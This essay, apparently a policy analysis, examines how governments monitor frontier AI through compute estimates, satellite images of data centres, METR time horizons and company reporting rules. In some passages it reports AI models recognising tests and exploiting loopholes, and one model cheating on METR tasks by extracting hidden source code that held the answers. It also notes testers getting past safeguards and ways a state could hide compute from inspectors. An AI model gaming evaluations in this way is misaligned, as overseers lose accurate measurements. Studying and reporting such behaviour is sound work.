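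If almost every helpful measure is worth its cost, a government can't use that fact to choose between them. Stronger cyber defences, better enforcement of chip rules and faster vaccine production could all improve the odds, so the same reasoning would justify each of them. Winter and Bullock would probably answer that governments should pay for all of these. Governments may have enough money for that, but finding enough staff is harder, because few people can test a frontier model and AI companies compete for them. Bullock (2026) mentions that Meta has offered some researchers ten-figure pay packages. The essay suggests easier hiring rules and a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

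Winter and Bullock say that UK AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far less than it should. The ratio is a poor guide to how much either country spends on monitoring, because these bodies also carry out research and develop standards, while export-control offices and intelligence agencies use their own budgets to collect information. Bullock also cites UK AISI's early successes as a sign that investing in talent is worthwhile. But an institute can hire good people and run good tests without improving its government's decisions, and a budget comparison can't show whether those decisions improved.

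It makes sense for agencies with limited staff to start with information that would otherwise be lost. Requiring companies to keep records of their training runs and serious incidents is fairly cheap, and nobody can recreate those records afterwards. Counting research papers can usually wait, because most of the papers will still be online in five years. Agencies should also avoid splitting their specialists across too many projects. In the previous section's example, a test had no value below about 63 per cent accuracy, so five understaffed projects may be worth less than one good one.

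### How monitoring can delay action or cause harm

A government can end up gathering information instead of using it. A minister who has set up a testing institute can tell critics that the government is dealing with AI, even if the institute's findings never lead to a rule. Companies that want to avoid regulation may welcome this, since they can keep asking for more studies.

Casper and colleagues think some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy repeat a pattern from earlier debates over tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without a more thorough understanding of the subject, and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action on the climate. They also object that an article calling for a high standard of evidence did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors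 had ties to for-profit companies.

These precedents are less conclusive than they look, because the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be real. Winter and Bullock choose examples in which regulation went badly, such as a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for prolonging air pollution that killed many people. Neither set of examples is evidence of how often early regulation turns out to be right.

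Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do, from process regulation, which covers how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A government that knows too little to decide on a ban may be right to postpone it, but it has reason to introduce a labelling or reporting rule sooner, since that is how it will learn enough to decide.

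"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and records of compute use. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it compares (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States) fully required developers to document their compute. Critics who demand more evidence but oppose all such requirements have a weak case, because the requirements would produce that evidence.

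But evidence rules do burden companies. Winter and Bullock say that one proposed US reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. This surely understates the work, because somebody would have had to prepare and check reports on the results of internal safety evaluations and the security of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Those people may otherwise have been testing the models. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea during the consultation. They asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government must protect the information.

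That last concern is serious, because a foreign spy who obtained a file on an unreleased model's capabilities and security would learn what to steal and how its owner protects it. Whittlestone and Clark largely avoided this problem in 2021 by proposing that governments look only at what an ordinary customer could see. An agency limited this way would learn little about unreleased models, which may be the ones that matter most. Winter and Bullock answer that agencies should start early, to practise handling secrets before the secrets become more dangerous. That makes much more sense if the first reports contain little that a rival could use than if a new agency receives the most sensitive material in its first year.

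Some also fear that governments will misuse what they build. Bullock compares this to giving regulators a hammer and trusting them not to imagine nails. He admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, and he relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. To limit the danger, he and Winter leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal.

### What governments may lose while they wait

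*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Waiting may not produce the evidence policymakers hope for. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government could therefore spend another year testing and have less reason to trust a reassuring result. That is an argument for investing in better tests, but also against making every policy depend on them.

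Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has a different worry about waiting. In August 2026 he asked whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He has in mind an international arrangement in which states would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather large groups of AI chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit.

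Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The first group includes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, or of a model that could substantially help someone build one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a government can hope to find the cluster, but running the finished model may take only a few. The developer will also have made many copies during training, and no state can reliably prove to another that it has deleted them all.

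The spread of hardware is somewhat easier to undo. A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but chips are also reaching smaller countries, through smuggling as well as lawful sales. Those chips would be hard to find later. By contrast, a state that refuses inspections now could still accept them later, so governments lose less by postponing that problem.

There is a strong argument for recording where chips go. These records provide evidence of a rival's total compute, and a government would also need them to enforce a limit. They are hard to reconstruct once the chips have changed hands several times.

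Barnett's argument gives weaker support for using monitoring as an alarm. He thinks governments should track AI capabilities so that they know when to restrain development, but he also thinks nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that we may recognise them only after passing them. If so, even a well-funded agency might not give a warning in time. Barnett's conclusion that governments should act early goes beyond monitoring, as do some of his proposals, such as limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. He describes the costs as relatively small, but they might be significant for small buyers.

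The value of preserving an option depends on how likely a government is to want it. Winter and Bullock also want to preserve options, but they regard an international ban on frontier development as a bad policy with no realistic chance of adoption soon. Someone who agrees with them would do less to keep such a ban possible.

### Deciding in advance what a finding will lead to

If-then commitments offer a compromise between acting now and just gathering information. They are promises or rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. A government might announce that if a model can give substantial help with a biological attack, its developer must strengthen security before releasing the model. The government doesn't need to know today whether any model will reach that point, but it knows why it is running the test, so the objection to monitoring without a plan no longer applies.

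Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes it harder for officials and companies to keep asking for more evidence, because they have to say what would convince them before they know whether the findings will suit them.

The condition is hard to choose. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek made this limit more or less obsolete within months, by apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency update such definitions, because it can act faster than a legislature. This would make the rule more accurate, but an agency that can easily change an outdated threshold can also change an inconvenient one, so the commitment would be less firm.

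Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold, and a model that recognises a test may appear to be below the threshold when it is not. And somebody must have the authority to declare that the condition has been met. One reader of Bullock's article commented that deciding when to use the government's new powers would be harder than building them. If-then commitments move that decision earlier but don't make it easy.

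The standard of proof can vary with the response. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This standard doesn't require proof that the models would help, so it will produce more false alarms. That is acceptable when the response is an extra safeguard or another round of tests, but it would be much harder to accept if each alarm stopped a country's chip exports. In the previous section's comparison, the sensitive test was the better one when the downsides of restricting were small, and it had no value when they were large.

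A government can respond to what it finds by monitoring more closely. It could begin with basic records of chips and large training runs, then require outside testing once a model passes a certain score, and place inspectors in the company only if the testers find something alarming. It would not have to pay for the most intrusive monitoring, or hold the most dangerous secrets, until it had a reason to. For the harms that Barnett considers irreversible, the record-keeping would have to start well before anyone expected the danger, since inspectors who arrive after a company has trained the model may be too late to contain it.

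## How accurately can outsiders measure compute and capabilities?

A government needs to know how accurate its measurements of AI are, because a measurement too inaccurate to change a decision is useless. Outsiders can usually estimate the power of a large, known data centre to within a factor of about 1.4. They are less accurate when estimating what a developer did with the chips inside. Measurements of capability became less reliable in 2026, because the best models became too capable for one of the main tests to measure well.

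### Counting chips

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through a handful of companies, so analysts often start by estimating how many chips those companies sell or make. They can divide a chipmaker's revenue by an estimated average price, or estimate how many chips the factories can produce. A chipmaker can't sell more chips than its scarcest part allows, and several parts are scarce. For example, only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Epoch AI uses the supply of this memory to estimate how many chips Huawei can make. The estimate is too low if the company has stockpiled or smuggled memory that the analyst doesn't know about.

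According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is 5 per cent of the total, which hardly affects an estimate of the world's compute but is more than enough to hide a secret project, because a developer can train a powerful model on 10,000 chips.

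Governments can estimate compute more accurately than outside researchers if they can see sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that even a classified state programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This helps most when the seller is under the government's own jurisdiction, since the US can demand records from Nvidia but not from Huawei. The records identify the buyer, but the buyer may have since moved the chips or rented them to someone else.

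### From a photograph to a number of chips

A second approach is to find the buildings and estimate what they contain. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units and measure their fans. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then lead to the number of chips:

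IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers themselves. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, based on its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. This almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. Estimates for other sites are less certain. Manufacturers' data suggest that the true capacity of a cooling unit can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, though where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of it. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80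 per cent of the time. But it adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar buildings.

The researchers can also misidentify equipment. They once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller one. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

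Estimating the compute at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia required several judgements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts the site at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that it could do as many operations per second as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. No outsider has counted the chips, so the researchers estimated the power from the cooling equipment and inferred that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. If they had assumed H100s, the same power would have suggested up to about 136,000 of them, because the Huawei chips do less computing per watt. They also assumed that 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If all the racks were in use, the estimate would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

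They then had to decide which buildings were running. In August 2026 they concluded that one more building was running, partly because moving fans had left coloured marks in a satellite image. This roughly doubled the estimate for the whole site, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Even so, the figure is good enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, so it would still be far smaller if it were really twice as large. But officials can't work out China's total compute by adding up the known sites. Epoch AI's database covers mostly American data centres, and as of 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to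 79 per cent.

Photographs are also poor evidence of who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese data centre, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. If it does neither, an estimate of ByteDance's compute could be wrong by the site's entire capacity, even if researchers measured the cooling accurately.

Few outsiders can check these figures independently. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies instead of publishing it.

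### How much compute went into a training run?

Suppose an analyst believes that a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, for 90 days, at 40 per cent of the peak. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more honest estimate would give a range for each number:

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
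| Chips | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is about 13 times the low one, a difference that can change how the law treats a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above 10²⁶. The model would be below both limits at the low figure and just above both at the high one. Four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

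If the errors are independent, the full range is too pessimistic, because the analyst would have to be wrong in the same direction about all three numbers to reach either end. The errors multiply, so they are easiest to combine as logarithms. The uncertainty on either side of the middle of each range is a factor of 2 for the chips, 1.29 for the share of peak speed and 1.41 for the days. If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, adding the squares of the logarithms and taking the square root gives a combined factor of about 2.3, and a 90 per cent range of roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The analyst could say with some confidence that the run was between the European and Californian limits.

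In this calculation, uncertainty about the number of chips accounts for about 70 per cent of the combined variance, while uncertainty about the share of peak speed accounts for only 10 per cent. An agency with one analyst to spare should therefore assign that person to estimating the number of chips.

These ranges don't account for some possible errors. A peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about right for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit ones. Doubling the peak to allow for this moves the narrower range to between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶, which again includes the Californian limit. The true change would probably be smaller, because developers may reach a lower share of the higher peak. The analyst may also be wrong to assume that the whole cluster worked on one model. The total also depends on whether it includes failed runs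 and earlier experiments, which outsiders rarely hear about.

If the developer publishes the model, analysts can check the answer another way. For most language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the analyst must count only those. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders know how much data it was trained on only if the developer discloses it. For a secret model, analysts have neither number and must go back to counting chips.

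### Could a country hide a large data centre?

All these estimates assume that someone has found the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, as long as the owner isn't trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

Cooling explains most of the difference. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a small building is suspicious. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

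| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 8 years |

The last column assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent of that peak. Sites that satellites are likely to miss would take many months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times as long to reach 10²⁶. These times are reassuring only if each site works alone. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state might divide a large run between buildings that each look unremarkable.

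The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from a single open study with a small sample, in which a computer classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Finding every real data centre is also not enough if the classifier raises many false alarms. Electricity records have the same problem with false alarms. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the United States alone had 137 large cryptocurrency mines, which also draw a steady supply day and night. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than open researchers can, though.

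Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state could put the building underground and generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough in principle for 100,000 H100s. The state would still have to get rid of the heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests using infrared images to look for hidden sites and inspecting any suspicious locations, but a rival would have to agree to the inspections.

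Satellites detect signs of power use, but chips do more computing per watt each year, by a factor of about 1.6 according to Scher and Thiergart. If that continues for five years, a 10-megawatt site will hold about ten times as much compute as it does today, so missing a data centre that uses barely enough power to be detected will be much more serious than it is now.

Monitors also have limited time to detect a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to slow down AI development, one six months behind the other. If the country that is behind has as much compute as the leader, it could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but a search that usually succeeds within a year might still be too slow. Construction gives some warning of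 large sites, though. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, some 20 months before Epoch AI judged the first building to be operational.

### METR's time horizon

Capabilities have no natural unit like the FLOP. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to provide one by comparing models with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because it is often several times faster than the expert.

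METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays programmers and other specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times. The model usually does worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

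probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

METR measures the horizon on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates in other fields, but their lengths differed greatly. The human times METR uses are also probably longer than someone who knows the project would need, because its contractors come to each task new. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

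METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes nearly every task, the results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100 hours. By May 2026, METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

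OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a further problem in June. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
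| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to complete the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

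The errors are large compared with the differences that governments want to measure. METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time have ranged from about four months to about seven. The standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, covers three doublings, or 12 to 21 months of progress at those rates. Chinese open models may trail American ones by only three to seven months, according to estimates in The Cipher Brief. METR can compare two models more precisely than it can measure either one, because both attempt the same tasks, but that doesn't help much if the tasks are too easy for both.

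Longer tasks would help for a while, but they are slow and expensive to produce because people have to complete them too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under researchers' direction, says that leading tests often become too easy within two years. It recommends tests that change regularly, with questions developers cannot see in advance.

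### What do outsiders miss when a model is unreleased?

Testers can only examine a model they can use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR more access than ordinary customers get, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. Without such a version, a tester may think a model is unable to do a task when it is only refusing. Reading the reasoning can also reveal that a model has recognised that it is being tested, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

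METR got this access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may well be right, but it is not an independent check on OpenAI.

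Even a good test gives only a lower limit on the capabilities a developer has. METR first tries different tools and instructions to get the best performance from a model, but a developer with months of practice might get more. The developer may also have a newer model. If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months and a company keeps its best model private for six, the private model's horizon would be about 1.8 to 2.8 times that of the best model outsiders can test. This assumes the company follows the general trend, but governments are often most worried about a sudden departure from it.

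A foreign government's secret model is even harder to assess, since testers are unlikely to get access. Outsiders can extrapolate from earlier models or look for indirect signs, such as how much AI research a company's own AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues consider these inferences far less reliable than a developer's own records.

Released models can also go unmeasured. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon. An official who treats METR's chart as a complete list of the strongest models could miss one that has already been released.

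### Why has compute become a weaker guide to capability?

Outsiders who cannot test a model often estimate its capabilities from its training compute, but compute now explains less of the difference in capabilities between models than it used to.

Better algorithms are one reason an analyst who measured a training run's compute perfectly would still be very unsure what the model could do. Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, from 3 to 60 times a year, implies that a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year could produce a model that would take anywhere from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. That range spans a factor of 20, compared with 13 in the training example.

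Outsiders also have little chance of detecting the research behind these improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites Barnett's earlier analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which is about one part in 31,000 of the training run in the example. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, researchers still need large clusters to find out whether an idea works at full scale.

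Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time they run it. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, or have it make several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of independent attempts, and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct solution, ten attempts will solve it 89 per cent of the time. The model's training total doesn't include this extra compute. Two testers can therefore get different results from the same model because one allowed it more compute, and a country with many chips may get better results from a given model than a country with few.

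A developer can also train its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a method known as distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers use American models this way to make faster and larger gains than they could alone, while saving their limited compute for other work. The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't appear in the imitator's total, so an analyst who looks only at the imitator's chips will underestimate its model's capabilities. That error is hard to estimate because outsiders rarely know how much of a model's training data came from another model.

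A country's total compute is a better guide to how widely it can use AI than to how good its best model is. Someone who steals or imitates a model can have its capabilities without paying for the original training run, but still needs chips to run each copy. A government will therefore learn fairly little from counting a rival's chips if it is worried about a single dangerous model, but much more if it is worried about millions of AI workers in the rival's companies or armed forces.

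## What do governments know about AI systems inside their own companies?

Governments know much less about the models that AI companies use internally than about the ones they release. In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to disclose how capable its unreleased models are or how much of its research those models do. Officials depend on voluntary tests, incident reports and figures that companies choose to publish. California and the European Union require more disclosure, but it is mainly about safety and covers little about the pace of AI research.

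A company's staff often use a new model for weeks or months before customers can. This delay mattered less when staff were mostly preparing a product for launch. They now also use unreleased models for AI research, so a model that no one outside the company has tested may help build its successor.

Outsiders could easily miss software progress inside an AI company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. A government counting the company's chips would not see this change.

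### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic publishes an index of AI R&D automation, which estimates the share of its AI research and engineering that its Claude models complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. It published the index in September, a few weeks before it filed for a stock-market listing, and investors may like a high figure. None of this shows that the index is wrong, but outsiders can't check it.

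The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 74 per cent as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the AI mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have done, and larger if it also helped people with the other 74 per cent.

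Chan and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if AI's research ability grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. They cite estimates for three areas of AI research which imply that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research. These estimates use limited historical data and assume that nothing else slows the research, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or the months that training runs can take.

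Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their basic model, its strength is:

total feedback = effect of existing algorithms on the rate of improvement + (effect of AI capabilities on the rate of improvement × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities)

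Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress speeds up by itself if the total is above 1. With invented figures of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress would slow down unless the company added people or chips. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and progress would speed up.

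To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent. Over ten points, research would need to become about four times as productive to meet the threshold, but at the estimated rate it would become 2.4 times as productive.

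The best available calculation is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this is a weak basis for reassurance. The 9 per cent figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the uncertainty in both their data and their model as vast. They also think the gain has been increasing. A government that wanted to act when the figure reached 15 per cent could not be confident today whether it had already done so.

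The companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They chose measures that companies could feasibly publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring similar figures, along with reports on how companies supervise their internal AI systems and how they decide to use them more widely.

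These indicators are more useful together. If AI's share of research rises but algorithms improve no faster than before, people or experiments are probably still the bottleneck. If both rise while staff numbers and compute stay the same, a government has much stronger evidence that the loop is speeding up. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated research and to activate them as such evidence appears.

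No independent organisation publishes a regular data series on AI R&D automation, though companies have begun to release some of their own data. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's release of figures on its models' perplexity over time (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a consistent series could help outsiders estimate the pace of progress. But companies measure different things and can stop publishing whenever they like. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic, call the voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven.

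### What must companies report?

The US government briefly required some companies to report on their AI models, including unreleased ones. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

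The duty began with training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model private. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, which Winter and Bullock compared to an occasional email. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. Under the rule, officials would have learned that a large training run was under way but not how much research the finished model was doing, since training compute is a poor guide to that.

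No binding federal duty replaced it. The main reporting laws now come from states and from the European Union:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What companies report | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and serious incidents |
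| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| When | Summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | Models within two weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

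California's quarterly summaries directly cover internal use, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They describe the company's own view of catastrophic risk, so a company could comply without disclosing what share of its research AI does. California is allowed, but not required, to share the reports with the federal government. The EU's rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to models kept inside the company. The incident deadlines in the table come from the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

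Chan and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Stricter enforcement would not fix this, because the problem is in what the rules require.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, a new body within the department, announced on 5 November, has taken over that work. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed its own, American officials would have fewer reports than they do now.

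### Has government testing changed any decisions?

CAISI's and UK AISI's tests have most clearly affected products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed some of its systems in response.

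In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this was taking longer on some newer models. It also reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from around 10 per cent to about 50 per cent in roughly two years. Those figures are now out of date because 2026 models are much more capable.

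None of these accounts identifies a government decision that the results changed. Officials may have used the results privately, and a minister may rightly do nothing after a good result. But outsiders can't show that the tests have affected a law, an export licence or a budget. CAISI's tests of Chinese models concern a foreign rival, so the next section covers them separately.

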